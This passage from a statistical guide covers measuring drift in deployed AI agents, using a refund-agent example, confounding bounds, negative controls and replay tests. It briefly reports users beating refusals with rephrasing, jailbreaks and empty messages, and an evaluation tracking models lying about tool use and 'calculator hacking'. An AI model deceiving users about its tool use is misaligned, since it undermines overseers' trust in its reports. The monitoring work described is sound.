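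Kireyev's study of refusals shows how much poor overlap can distort an estimate. Llama-2-13b-chat refused 68% of the risky prompts in its sample, and the fitted probability of refusal was above 0.9 for nearly half of the prompts, which left few similar prompts that had received an answer. Without adjustment, refused users were about 16 percentage points less likely to continue. The doubly robust estimate of this difference was 24.5 points, and trimming reduced it to 18.0. Kireyev attributes the 24.5-point estimate to the outcome model's predictions for prompts that Llama almost always refused.

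### Do the estimators agree?

Kireyev ran four estimators on each model: matching on the moderation score, matching on the score and the text, a doubly robust estimator, and the same estimator after trimming. These estimators measured a refusal's effect on users, not drift, but estimating drift is nearly the same statistical problem.

In the main group of 13 datasets, the doubly robust estimate typically differed by 1.0 point from the trimmed estimate, by 1.2 points from matching on text and score, and by 4.4 points from matching on the moderation score alone. The overall agreement is reassuring, but the results for some models varied a lot. Before any adjustment, users refused by Koala-13b, an open chatbot, were 21 points less likely to continue.

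| Koala-13b: effect of a refusal on continuing | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| No adjustment | −21 |
| Matching on moderation score | −16.0 |
| Matching on text and score | −10.6 |
| Doubly robust | −3.1 |
| Doubly robust, trimmed | −3.5 |

The doubly robust estimate suggests that the difference came mostly from what people asked. Users who send the prompts that Koala tends to refuse are more likely to leave even when they get an answer. But matching on text gives an effect more than three times as large. The two methods cover different prompts, since matching uses only those with near-duplicates. The doubly robust models also had to learn from 1,025 features and only 2,431 conversations. It's hard to say which estimate is closer to the truth. An operator who found such a gap in a drift study should report it and look at which requests cause it, because it would be easy to pick the estimator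 with the most convenient answer.

Adjustment doesn't always shrink an effect. For GPT-4o-mini on risky prompts, the unadjusted difference was +2 points, but the doubly robust estimate was −4.9. All four estimators assume that the recorded features are sufficient, so they could agree and still be wrong if a missing feature biased them all in the same direction.

### How precise is the six-point change?

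Unequal weights cost precision. The *effective sample size* is the number of equally weighted cases that would give the same precision:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_j w_j\big)^2}{\sum_j w_j^2} = \frac{1{,}000^2}{600 \times \tfrac{1}{9} + 400 \times 4} = 600.$$

September's 1,000 requests therefore give about as much precision as 600 unweighted requests when the analyst weights them to match March's mix. Most of the loss comes from the 400 requests without proof, which are weighted up to represent 800.

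If all cases are independent, the variance of the estimated change is approximately

$$\sum_s p_1(s)^2\left[\frac{\pi_1(s)\,(1-\pi_1(s))}{n_1(s)} + \frac{\pi_2(s)\,(1-\pi_2(s))}{n_2(s)}\right],$$

where $n_t(s)$ is the number of requests of kind $s$ in period $t$. The standard error is 1.84 points, and the 95% interval for the 6-point change runs from about 2.4 to 9.6. Simply treating September as 600 ordinary cases gives a wider interval, 1.7 to 10.3, because it ignores how much of the variation in refunds proof already explains.

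Repeat customers widen this interval. If each customer sends $m$ requests and the agent's decisions on those requests have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance grows by a factor of about $1 + (m-1)\rho$. With five requests per customer and a correlation of 0.5, the variance triples and the interval runs from about −0.2 to 12.2. The estimate is still 6 points, but the interval now includes zero, so the data are consistent with no change in the agent.

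The increase can be much larger than threefold. Kireyev's data for GPT-3.5-Turbo contain 29,936 risky conversations, 76% of them from addresses that appear more than once. When Kireyev grouped the conversations by address, the standard error grew by a factor of 6.55. The estimated effect was still +8.2 points, but its interval widened from [6.0, 10.3] to [−5.9, 22.2]. Variance is the square of the standard error, so the conversations carried about as much information as 700 independent ones.

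To account for this, the analyst can use a *bootstrap* that draws whole customers at random, with replacement, and keeps all their requests from both months. After each draw, the analyst refits the models and recalculates the change. The spread of a thousand such estimates gives the interval. If the log lacks user identifiers, grouping near-duplicate prompts is a partial substitute. Kireyev did this for the models without user data, and the intervals barely changed. Repeated users could still have been a problem there, because one person can send many different prompts.

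### Testing whether anything changed

Sometimes the operator first wants to know whether the action depends on the period at all, given the situation. The hypothesis to test is that $\pi_1(s) = \pi_2(s)$ for every kind of situation $s$ in the reference mix. An ordinary test of the two months' overall refund rates isn't enough, because it could reject equality when only the case mix has changed.

*Context-Aware Drift Detection* (Cobb and Van Looveren, 2022) illustrates this problem with a camera system that identifies animals. A batch of images taken at night differs from the full reference set, so an ordinary test raises an alarm every night. *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* (2023) argues that even well-calibrated detectors are of little use if they can't ignore such expected changes. Cobb and Van Looveren's method lets the analyst specify which context may vary, then tests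 for differences that the context doesn't explain.

To test the refund agent for change, the analyst computes a statistic that is large when the agent acted differently in similar situations, such as the squared difference in refund rates for each kind of request, averaged over September's mix. Squaring prevents a rise for one kind from cancelling a fall for another. The analyst then randomly relabels each request's period, assigning "September" with probability 3/4 to requests with proof and 1/3 to those without, and recalculates the statistic. The analyst repeats this for, say, 1,000 relabelings. The p-value is the share of relabelings in which the statistic is at least as large as it was with the real labels.

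The analyst has to reassign the month labels using the propensity score. Shuffling them freely would make requests with proof equally common in both months, and the relabeled data would lose the real data's shift in case mix.

In Cobb and Van Looveren's simulations, ordinary tests produced far too many false alarms when the context narrowed even slightly, while theirs stayed accurate. In an experiment with six broad categories of image, their test also detected a change in one or two categories more reliably than an ordinary test, and the two did equally well when three or more had changed. That is encouraging for detecting drift, since an update might affect only a few kinds of request. However, the simulations used independent cases. Relabeling requests one by one treats a persistent customer's forty requests as forty separate pieces of evidence, so the test must account for repeat users,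 just as the interval must.

The operator needs the estimated change and its interval as well as the p-value, because a small p-value doesn't show whether the change is large enough to matter. With enough traffic, the test will detect a difference of a tenth of a point.

### How many cases, and how often to look

The opposite mistake is to treat a nonsignificant result as proof that the agent is stable. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change from $\pi_1$ to $\pi_2$ with a test at the 5% level, the analyst needs roughly

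$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[\pi_1(1-\pi_1) + \pi_2(1-\pi_2)\big]}{(\pi_2 - \pi_1)^2}$$

independent cases in each period. For a rise from 10% to 11%, that is about 14,700. If repeat customers triple the variance, the requirement rises to about 44,000, and uneven weights raise it further.

The number of cases needed depends heavily on the size of the change and how rare the behavior is. Detecting a rise from 10% to 15% takes only about 680 cases per period. Detecting a misbehavior that doubles from 10 to 20 per 100,000 responses takes about 235,000, though operators would be alarmed by such a change. For behaviors that rare, a month of matched traffic from a small company is too little data to tell whether the rate changed, and the analyst should report how large a change could have gone undetected.

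Frequent checking raises the risk of a false alarm. If the agent is unchanged, a test at the 5% level gives a false alarm one time in twenty, and an operator who runs twelve independent tests in a year has a 46% chance of at least one, since $1 - 0.95^{12} = 0.46$. Comparing every month with the same March baseline lowers that figure a little, but the false alarms then tend to occur together. If the agent was unusually strict in March by chance, it will look more lenient in April, May and June, and three alarms in a row will seem to confirm a change.

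Retesting the same comparison as new data arrive also raises the false alarm rate. With ten equally spaced tests on a growing sample, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%, and it keeps rising with further tests. Testing many actions or kinds of request, or trying several matching rules, has a similar effect.

The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of planned tests. With twelve tests, each uses a threshold of about 0.4%, and keeping the same power requires about 75% more cases per period. An operator who wants to watch continuously can use a *confidence sequence*, a series of intervals built to have a 95% chance of all containing the true value. Each interval is wider than an ordinary one, but the operator can check the results after every request and stop at any time without raising the false alarm rate. For a monthly report, it is often enough to name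 one main action and one reference mix in advance, and to treat any other finding as a lead to check on the next month's data.

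## What unrecorded changes in users and tasks do to the estimate

Weighting, outcome regression and the doubly robust estimator all attributed six points of the refund agent's rise to a change in its behavior, but each used only what the log records. A *hidden confounder* is an unrecorded feature of users or tasks that affects the agent's action and becomes more or less common over time. One hidden confounder could produce all six points even if the agent never changed.

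### Six points without any drift

Suppose the company's software shows the agent how long each customer has had an account, but the log records only the customer's message and any proof of hardship. The agent is more generous to long-standing customers all year. Over the summer the company cuts its advertising, so fewer new customers write in and the share of long-standing customers rises.

| Requests | Granted to long-standing customers | Granted to others | Long-standing share, March | Long-standing share, September | Overall rate, March | Overall rate, September |
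|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without proof | 30% | 5% | 20% | 40% | 10% | 15% |
| With proof | 80% | 40% | 50% | 75% | 60% | 70% |

The analyst sees only the last two columns, which match the earlier example. On March's mix of requests, the adjusted change is again $0.2 \times 10 + 0.8 \times 5 = 6$ points, but this time none of it comes from the agent.

To find the size of the error, consider one kind of request. Let $g_1$ be the agent's grant rate for customers with the hidden feature, $g_0$ its rate for those without it, and $q_t$ the share of requests in period $t$ that come from customers with the feature. An unchanged agent grants $q_t g_1 + (1 - q_t) g_0$ of these requests in period $t$. Subtracting March's rate from September's leaves

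$$\text{bias} = (g_1 - g_0)\,(q_2 - q_1).$$

The bias is the feature's effect on the action times the change in its frequency. It is $0.25 \times 0.20 = 5$ points without proof and $0.40 \times 0.25 = 10$ points with proof. There is no bias if the feature stays equally common or does not affect the agent's action.

VanderWeele and Arah (2011) derived a general class of such formulas in *Unmeasured Confounding for General Outcomes, Treatments, and Confounders*. For a hidden feature with several categories, such as the customer's country, *Bounding the Risk Difference Bias Given Incomplete Parameters* (2026) adds up one product per category.

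If the agent also changes, its grant rates need a time index. The measured change for one kind of request is then

$$\big[q_2\,(g_{1,2} - g_{1,1}) + (1 - q_2)\,(g_{0,2} - g_{0,1})\big] + (g_{1,1} - g_{0,1})\,(q_2 - q_1),$$

where the second index on $g$ is the period. The part in square brackets is the real change in the agent, averaged over September's customers, and the rest is bias.

The two parts can cancel out. Suppose an update makes the agent stricter with everyone. For requests without proof, its approval rate falls from 30% to 22% for long-standing customers and from 5% to 2% for others. For requests with proof, the rates fall from 80% to 70% and from 40% to 30%, respectively. If the customers shift as before, the agent still grants $0.4 \times 22 + 0.6 \times 2 = 10\%$ of requests without proof and $0.75 \times 70 + 0.25 \times 30 = 60\%$ of those with proof, so the adjusted change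 is zero.

Checks of balance and overlap can't reveal either problem, because they compare only recorded features. Collecting more requests would only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong value.

### How strong would the hidden feature have to be?

A hidden feature can explain a 5-point rise only if its effect and the change in its share are both at least 5 points, because neither factor in the formula can exceed 100 points. A 5-point effect would be enough only if the share rose by the full 100 points. If the share rose by 10 points, the agent would have to grant refunds 50 points more often to customers who have the feature. If it rose by 20 points, the difference would have to be 25 points.

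Sometimes the operator can measure one of the two factors. It might look up the account ages behind a few hundred requests from each month and learn that the long-standing share rose by 20 points. If it also assumes that the agent never favors newcomers, the bias must lie between 0 and 20 points. *Bounding the Risk Difference Bias Given Incomplete Parameters* derives bounds of this kind and warns that choosing the direction of the effect requires background knowledge. This range is too wide to make the refund estimate reliable, but it does rule out that the shift in account ages made the estimated rise in leniency too small.

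When neither factor is known, the analyst can try plausible values for both. *Why Does Parental Divorce Lower Children's Educational Attainment?* does this and subtracts their product from both the estimate and its confidence interval. With independent cases, the interval for the refund agent's six-point change ran from 2.4 to 9.6. A hidden shift half as strong as the one in the example would create 3 points of bias, leaving an estimate of 3 points and an interval from −0.6 to 6.6.

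### Where hidden shifts come from

A doctor may notice how ill a patient looks without writing it down, but a language model responds only to its input and settings. A customer's honesty or desperation can therefore affect the model's decision only through something in the input. If the log holds the exact input and settings, most hidden confounders are missing only from the analyst's summary of the log, and the analyst can recover them with better features or closer reading. Most logs are less complete than this, and the summaries leave out still more.

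**New users with different aims.** Newcomers accounted for most of the change in Copilot's traffic. Hicke and Tomlinson found that frequent and occasional users differed from each other about ten times as much as individual users changed over their time on the service. Frequent users already behaved differently in their first conversations. If a discount site sends many bargain hunters to the refund agent, their messages may match March's on every coded feature but have a tone that makes the agent trust them less.

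**Users who learn what works.** Users have a reason to change their wording when the agent refuses them. Kireyev had a language model classify what users wrote after a refusal. Of the messages that contained text, 58% retried or rephrased the request and about 20% used jailbreak tactics, compared with 6.5% after the model had complied. A user who finds wording that works may open with it next time and share it with others. September's opening messages would then be more persuasive than March's, even if they asked for the same things.

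Some users of GPT-3.5-Turbo learned to send an empty message after a refusal, which made the model try again. In that dataset, 41% of the messages after a refusal were empty, and in a spot check the model frequently produced what it had just refused. If an analyst scored the final outcome of each conversation, the model would appear to become more permissive as more users learned to do this. Scoring the first reply instead avoids the problem.

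An outside event, such as a postal strike, could delay thousands of returns. If the agent sees the tracking data and excuses the delays, but the log keeps only the customers' messages, the agent will appear to have become more lenient about late returns.

The agent's tools can change. For example, the order lookup might start to include an item's repair history, so the agent learns which products break often. If the log records only that the agent called the tool, cases from before and after the change would look identical.

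**Unlogged instructions and settings.** An operator may test a new prompt on a tenth of its traffic without recording which conversations received it. Logs may also omit the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, as the LMSYS collection does. If a single choice between refusing and answering determines the reply, halving the temperature squares the odds, so a refusal rate of 20% (odds of 1 to 4) falls to about 6% (1 to 16). If more users lowered the temperature over time, the model would seem to have become more permissive.

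### When the agent decides who comes back

The agent's own decisions can also change who its users are. In seven of the 13 datasets for which Kireyev had a precise estimate, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message in the same conversation. There is less evidence on long-term effects. Kireyev cites a study of a banking chatbot in which a single failed exchange preceded about 45% of long-term abandonments, though some of those customers might have left anyway.

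Such an effect could build up over several months. Suppose each customer without proof writes to the refund agent once a month, and 95% of those who get a refund write again the next month, compared with 80% of those who are refused. The agent grants 30% of requests from long-standing customers and 5% of those from others, so 84.5% of long-standing customers and 80.75% of others return each month. If no new customers arrive, the long-standing share rises from 20% in March to about 25% in September, and the agent's overall grant rate rises from 10% to 11.2% even though the agent hasn't changed. That increase is much smaller than the 5 points in the example, but it could still look as if the agent was slowly becoming more lenient.

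Feedback can also hide a real change. Suppose an update in April makes the agent more lenient with requests that lack proof, and word spreads among people with weak claims. By September, so many of them are writing in that the grant rate is back at 10%. Any one customer has a better chance than in March, but the matched comparison shows no change. Comparing the week before the update with the week after gives users less time to respond, but this doesn't help with gradual drift, which has no date to compare around.

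An operator can't assume the feedback is the same size as in another service, or even in another part of its own service. Each refusal by the same snapshot of GPT-4o reduced continued conversation by 7.6 points in Kireyev's general traffic but by 2.9 points in a sample chosen for risky messages.

### A bound for matched pairs

The bias formula requires guesses about a particular hidden feature. In 1987 the statistician Paul Rosenbaum introduced a *sensitivity analysis* that summarizes all hidden features in one number. It calculates how strong they would have to be together to account for a result. As with the propensity score, the period takes the place of the treatment.

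Suppose an analyst has matched March requests to September ones, all from different customers. In 100 of the pairs, the agent granted exactly one of the two requests, and in 65 of these *discordant* pairs it granted the September request. If neither the agent nor any hidden feature had changed, the granted request would be equally likely to come from either month, and the chance of 65 or more coming from September would be about 0.2%. This looks like strong evidence that the agent became more lenient.

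Now let hidden differences shift the odds in each pair by up to a factor of $\Gamma$ (gamma). The probability that the granted request is September's can then be anything from $1/(1+\Gamma)$ to $\Gamma/(1+\Gamma)$. Wilson (2026), in *Randomization Inference for Matched Pairs with Binary Outcomes*, gives the worst-case p-value as the tail of a binomial distribution, which here is

$$p_{\max}(\Gamma) = \Pr\!\left[\text{Binomial}\!\left(100,\ \frac{\Gamma}{1+\Gamma}\right) \ge 65\right].$$

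| Largest shift in the odds, $\Gamma$ | Probability that the granted request is September's, at most | Worst-case p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 50.0% | 0.002 |
| 1.2 | 54.5% | 0.022 |
| 1.3 | 56.5% | 0.053 |
| 1.5 | 60.0% | 0.18 |
| 2.0 | 66.7% | 0.68 |

The result stops being significant at the 5% level when $\Gamma$ reaches about 1.29, or about 1.21 with a two-sided test. A hidden factor that changed the odds by less than a third could therefore explain the result.

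To judge whether such a factor is plausible, it helps to split $\Gamma$ in two. Take a pair in which only one customer has the hidden feature. Let $\Lambda$ be the odds that this customer's request is September's, and $\Delta$ the odds that it is the one the agent granted. The granted request is September's if both are true or if neither is, so the odds are

$$\Gamma = \frac{\Lambda\Delta + 1}{\Lambda + \Delta}.$$

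A feature with both odds at about 2.1 gives a $\Gamma$ of 1.3. Shifts of this size occur in traffic. For example, the odds that a Copilot user wanted to generate text doubled in half a year. That feature was easy to record, but an unrecorded one could change as much.

Among refund requests without proof, the rise in long-standing customers gives $\Lambda = 2.7$, and the agent's preference for them gives $\Delta = 8.1$. Together they produce a $\Gamma$ of 2.1 in pairs that contain one customer of each type. Many pairs contain two customers of the same type, so the effect across all discordant pairs is weaker, and about 61 in 100 would favor September. An unchanged agent would reach 65 or more in roughly a quarter of such studies.

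$\Gamma$ bounds the bias in the worst pair, which can make the analysis too pessimistic. If even one September request was of a kind that could never have occurred in March, the true worst-case $\Gamma$ would be infinite. Hasegawa and Small (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis for matched pair analysis of binary data*, show that for yes-or-no outcomes the same calculation is also valid for average bias. The 65-to-35 split therefore loses statistical significance if hidden differences raise the average probability from 50% to about 56%, however unevenly they are spread over the pairs.

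More pairs raise the limit. With 650 of 1,000 discordant pairs favoring September, it rises from 1.29 to about 1.66. At the same 65-to-35 split, it can never pass $65/35 = 1.86$, because a hidden factor of that strength would produce the split by itself. Wilson calls this ceiling, which no sample size can overcome, the *design sensitivity*.

The usual pair test can reject only the hypothesis that the agent's treatment of every request stayed the same. Rejecting it doesn't show that the agent became more lenient on balance, since an update can make an agent more lenient with some requests and stricter with others. An interval that allows for changes in both directions is wider. In Wilson's example of 1,000 pairs, 70 favor one condition and 30 the other, for an estimated effect of 4 points. The textbook 90% interval runs from about 2.4 to 5.6 points, and Wilson's from 0.55 to 7.45.

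### What a large bound leaves open

The classic example of a large bound is the $\Gamma$ of about 6 that Rosenbaum found for a study of heavy smoking and lung cancer. As Hasegawa and Small recount, to explain the association, an unobserved cause would have to multiply the odds of smoking by six and also predict lung cancer almost perfectly, and it is hard to think of one that does both.

Kireyev treats a bound of 3 or more as strong and one below 1.5 as suggestive at best. In six of the 13 main datasets, the bound exceeded 3 under at least one form of matching, and the highest was 6.34, for the March 2023 snapshot of GPT-4. These bounds apply to hidden differences between refused and answered requests, so a drift study has to calculate its own for hidden differences between months.

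A large bound can mislead, as one of the six results shows. When Kireyev matched GPT-4o-mini's general traffic on the moderation score alone, a refusal appeared to make users 13.1 points less likely to continue, with a bound of 4.94. Matching on the text as well reduced the estimate to 1.5 points, and the doubly robust estimate was 1.0 point, with an interval that included zero. Differences in message content, which the score-only matching had left out, evidently accounted for most of the apparent effect, even though the bound had made it look very robust.

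$\Gamma$ therefore measures how much hidden bias the result could withstand, not how much exists. Judging whether the real bias is smaller takes knowledge from outside the calculation. No value of $\Gamma$ can show that a study is free of hidden bias, although *The Contribution of the Internet to Promoting Mental Health for Older Adults*, a survey study in China, describes $\Gamma = 2$ as a commonly used threshold for claiming this. A small bound doesn't prove that there is bias either, because it may only mean that the study had few discordant pairs.

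In a drift study, the recorded features are usually the best guide to how much an unrecorded one could move the estimate. The analyst can leave out one important feature at a time, such as proof of hardship, and see how far the estimate moves. If leaving out proof of hardship moves it by 22 points, an unrecorded feature a third as important could easily move it by six. This comparison can't rule out an unrecorded feature that matters more than anything in the log.

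### Comparing each customer with themselves

Comparing pairs of situations from the same customer holds that customer's fixed traits constant, but it also assumes that nothing relevant about the customer changed between the two dates.

The traffic-accident study that Hasegawa and Small reanalyze shows how much depends on that assumption. It followed 699 drivers who owned a cellphone and had been in a collision, and checked whether each was on the phone in the ten minutes before the crash and in the same ten minutes on an earlier day. When the comparison day was one week earlier, 164 drivers had used the phone only before the crash and 21 only on the earlier day, and the bound was 5.53. When it was each driver's busiest phone day of the previous three, the counts were 135 and 43, and the bound fell to 2.40. The drivers were the same people, but their circumstances had changed, and someone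 who was at home during the comparison period, for instance, may have used a landline.

*Applying two approaches to detect unmeasured confounding due to time-varying variables* examines the same weakness in vaccine safety studies that compare each person's risk at different times. It tests what kind of hidden factor could explain a threefold rise in the rate of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart. A factor more common in the risk period could explain the rise if it multiplied the risk there more than sevenfold, but one more common in the comparison period could not, even at the greatest strengths tested. Establishing which way a suspected feature moved is similarly useful in a drift study, because a feature that moved the wrong way can't explain the result.

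In the refund example, pairing by customer would not remove the bias from account age. If "long-standing" means at least a year, a customer who joined last July has had an account for eight months in March and fourteen in September. An unchanged agent will treat this customer more leniently in September. Accounts only get older, so these changes all push the estimate toward leniency.

People's uses of a chatbot can change too. Among the Copilot users Hicke and Tomlinson studied, the number of different purposes and subjects each user brought to it fell by roughly 10 to 30% over time. A returning customer's later requests may therefore be narrower in range and more serious than the earlier ones.

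Pairing by user can add bias because persistent users supply many of the pairs. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, Kireyev's text-matched estimate of a refusal's effect was +7.0 points, but it fell to +1.9 (interval −3.5 to +7.3) when only pairs from different users were included. Kireyev concludes that the apparent effect came from individuals who kept pushing after a refusal.

### Negative controls

Another approach is to look for change in an outcome that the agent could not have affected. *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) sets out two conditions for a valid *negative-control outcome*. The exposure under study must not affect it, and it must share the sources of bias of the outcome of interest. In a drift study, the control must therefore be an outcome that changes with the hidden shift in users but not with a change in the agent.

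Suppose the shop's software applies a fixed rule for offering free return shipping before the agent sees a request. The rule gives free shipping to 90% of long-standing customers and 30% of others. Among requests without proof of hardship, the share that get free shipping rises from 42% in the first month to 54% in the second. Since nobody changed the rule, the mix of customers must have changed, so matching requests on proof of hardship did not make the two months comparable.

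The control reveals a hidden shift but doesn't give its size. Free shipping rose by 12 points, while the bias in the refund comparison was 5 points, because the rule depends more on account age than the agent does. Subtracting the control's change from the refund estimate would turn a 5-point rise into a 7-point fall, and the analyst would report that an unchanged agent had become stricter. Subtraction works only if the hidden feature affects both outcomes by the same amount. It would be safer here to look up what the control's rule depends on and add that feature to the matching.

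A control that doesn't move is also only weak evidence against a hidden confounder. If September's customers write more persuasively, their wording may affect the agent's responses but not the shipping rule. *Negative controls*, a paper on the method's pitfalls, adds that two opposing biases can cancel out in the control. A control can also move for reasons other than a hidden confounder, such as a change in how the software records its outcome. Bots and colleagues recommend deciding in advance what counts as a null result, so that the analyst can't dismiss an inconvenient one afterwards.

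With many controls, an analyst can estimate the typical size of hidden bias. Bots and colleagues describe a method that fits a bell curve to the controls' estimates and compares the main result with that curve instead of with zero. Suppose forty controls moved by 2 points on average between March and September, and their biases had a standard deviation of 3 points. Assuming independent cases, the six-point change had a standard error of 1.84 points and a p-value of about 0.001 when compared with zero. When compared with the curve, its p-value is about 0.26.

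This method doesn't need one perfect control, but it assumes that the bias in the main result comes from the same distribution as the biases in the controls. The original application used 37 controls in one case and 67 in another, and few operators have that many fixed decisions in their logs. Fixed rules are also poor controls for an agent that reads whole messages. A frozen snapshot of the agent is a closer control because it responds to the same wording and circumstances.

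## Checking the result against replays, unchanged models and shared cases

A company that saved a copy of its March agent can test a drift estimate directly by replaying September's logged requests to the copy or by sending the copy part of September's live traffic.

### Replaying the log

Matching and weighting estimate what March's agent would have done with September's requests, and replay finds out by trying. In the version of the refund example where both the case mix and the agent change, giving each month's 1,000 requests to both agents would produce about these grant rates:

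| | March's requests | September's requests |
|---|---|---|
| March's agent | 20% | 40% |
| September's agent | 26% | 48% |

The difference within each column is the drift, which is 6 points on March's mix of requests and 8 on September's. Weighting gave the same figures, but replay doesn't require a propensity score or caliper, and it doesn't exclude unusual requests for lack of a match.

Replay also removes many hidden confounders, such as the rise in long-standing customers that looked like drift in the earlier example. If the stored input includes the account ages the live agent saw, March's agent will also grant about 48% of September's requests, and the apparent drift will disappear.

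If the log left out the account ages, March's agent would have less information in the replay than September's agent had when it handled the requests, so comparing the replayed decisions with September's log would be misleading. Replaying the incomplete requests to both agents is safer. An unchanged agent's decisions would then differ only by chance, though the estimate for an agent that did change could still be too large or too small.

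### OpenAI's test of replay

The study by Williams and colleagues tested replay on a large scale as a way to forecast how often a new model would misbehave after release. The new model answered conversations from the previous model's deployment, and a GPT-5 grader checked its replies for misbehavior. Replay for detecting drift follows the same procedure.

The study covered four deployments in the GPT-5 series. For GPT-5.4, the researchers finalized forecasts for 20 categories of misbehavior before looking at the model's behavior in production. The table shows rates for five of these categories, in cases per 100,000 responses.

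| Misbehavior | GPT-5.2 in use | GPT-5.4, forecast by replay | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Replay predicted the large rise in lying about tools almost exactly. It failed badly on *calculator hacking*, in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. Comparing the replayed rate with GPT-5.2's logged rate would have suggested a sixfold improvement, but the behavior more than tripled.

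Replay was better at predicting large changes than small ones. Across three releases, 13 rates of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and replay correctly predicted the direction of 12. OpenAI's existing test, which uses prompts that made earlier models misbehave, correctly predicted seven. But replay's estimates of GPT-5.4's rates were no more accurate on average than assuming the rates hadn't changed since GPT-5.2. Replay's estimates were closer in eight of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but in only three of the other nine.

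The refund agent's rise from 20% to 26% is a factor of 1.3, and replay did poorly on changes of about that size. Replay may do better on refunds, because the misbehaviors tested are far rarer and small flaws in a replay can change a rare rate several times over.

### Separating changed traffic from a poor replay

Williams and colleagues traced the errors by also replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations to GPT-5.4. Let $r(X)$ be the rate of a misbehavior when model $X$ is in use, and $r(X \to Y)$ the rate when $X$ answers conversations from $Y$'s deployment. The forecast's error is then a product of two ratios:

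$$\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4)} = \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4 \to 5.4)} \times \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r(5.4)}.$$

The first ratio on the right varies only the source of the conversations, so it measures the error from changed traffic. The other ratio compares replay with real use for the same model and deployment, so it measures the error from a replay environment that doesn't match the real one. The two errors can partly cancel.

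The biggest errors came mostly from the environment, since changes in traffic never accounted for more than a factor of about 2.5. The forecast for calculator hacking was too low by a factor of 21, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight. The researchers suspect the main cause was that the software that generated the replays differed from the production software, and they have since corrected this difference.

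In a drift study, only the environment's part is an error, because the analyst wants to hold the traffic fixed. A forecaster, by contrast, wants to know what will happen in next month's traffic. The analyst can check the environment by replaying September's log to September's agent. If the agent granted 48% of the requests in deployment but only 44% in the replay, any comparison between a replay and a log could be off by about four points.

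Comparing one replay with another removes some of this error. On conversations from GPT-5.2's deployment, the replayed rate of hateful content was 14.3 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2 and 25.1 for GPT-5.4. Both figures were lower than the rates in deployment, but the rate rose between the two models there too. The comparison works less well when a flaw in the replay affects one version more than the other. For example, a faulty browser tool could hide calculator hacking in a model prone to it and make no difference to a model that never does it.

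### Why agents are hard to replay

A chatbot's next reply depends mostly on text in the log. But an agent's task may include hundreds of tool calls that read or change things outside the conversation, such as a code repository or a customer's account. Files the agent read in March may have changed by September. The operator also can't let a replayed agent act on live systems, where it might issue real refunds.

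Memory causes a similar problem. If the agent rewrote its memory over the summer and nobody kept a copy, the company can't restore the agent as it was in March, even if it still has the weights. The company may not have the weights, because providers retire old models.

A replay also runs out of recorded events once the agent does something new. If the March agent asks a customer why the return was late and the September agent didn't, the log has no reply from the customer. The cleanest replay therefore covers a single decision. For the refund agent, the company can supply the stored order record, wait for the agent to call the refund tool, and record the call without carrying it out.

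For longer tasks, a language model can simulate the tools. Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. They gave the simulator the original run, so that it could return the same results for identical calls, and a copy of the code from that time. The simulator could also search a database of past tool calls and use read-only versions of network services.

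Another model tested the simulation by judging which of two continuations of a task was real and which was simulated. The simulated version passed as real 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% of the time with all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When GPT-5.4 reran its own tasks, it misbehaved at rates similar to those in real use.

This is encouraging, but the sample contained only tasks for which OpenAI had the full state of the code. GPT-5.4 was also both the simulator and the basis for the judge, so the two may have missed the same things.

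Researchers without a private log can replay public conversations. Williams and colleagues did this with 100,000 WildChat conversations per model. Their predictions of production rates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private data. With the public conversations, they correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, which is better than chance but too unreliable to establish whether a particular model has drifted.

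### Keeping an old version in service

If the company runs the old version alongside the new one, it doesn't have to simulate customers, because real customers respond to both. The company sends a random share of September's requests to a frozen copy of March's agent, with March's memory, prompt and tools.

Suppose that, among requests without proof of hardship, the share from long-standing customers rises from 20% to 40%. March's agent grants 30% of the requests from long-standing customers and 5% of the rest. Suppose an update also raises these rates to 40% and 10%.

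| Requests without proof | March | September | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live agent | 10% | 22% | +12 points |
| Frozen copy | 10% | 15% | +5 points |
| Difference | | | +7 points |

The copy did not change, so its 5-point rise must come from the requests. Subtracting that rise leaves 7 points, which is the true effect of the update on September's customers ($0.4 \times 10 + 0.6 \times 5$). The analyst doesn't need to know anyone's account age to calculate this. Economists call the method *difference in differences*.

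With random assignment, the September column alone would be enough, since $22 - 15 = 7$. The March figures matter when the frozen model is not a copy of March's agent or when customers choose their version. The subtraction is then valid only if both rates would have changed by the same number of points without the update.

That assumption can fail when different users choose each version. Suppose customers pick a version from a menu, and the share of long-standing customers rises to 40% among the live agent's users but stays at 20% among the copy's. The copy's rate stays at 10%, so the analyst subtracts nothing and reports 12 points of drift, overstating it by 5 points.

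A different kind of frozen model may also respond differently to the same shift. If it favors long-standing customers by 10 points instead of 25, its rate rises by only 2 points, and 3 points of bias remain.

Randomly assigned groups can also become less comparable over time. If the company assigns each customer permanently to one version, and customers who get refunds are more likely to return, the two versions will gradually end up with different kinds of customers. Assigning each new request at random prevents this, although a customer may then notice that the agent is inconsistent.

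The check also needs a lot of traffic. If a tenth of September's 1,000 requests go to the copy and all cases are independent, the 95% interval for the 8-point difference in overall grant rates extends about 10 points either way. An even split reduces that to about 6. Replaying all 1,000 requests to both agents reduces it to about 4, because each agent then decides 1,000 requests instead of 500.

### Comparisons that should find nothing

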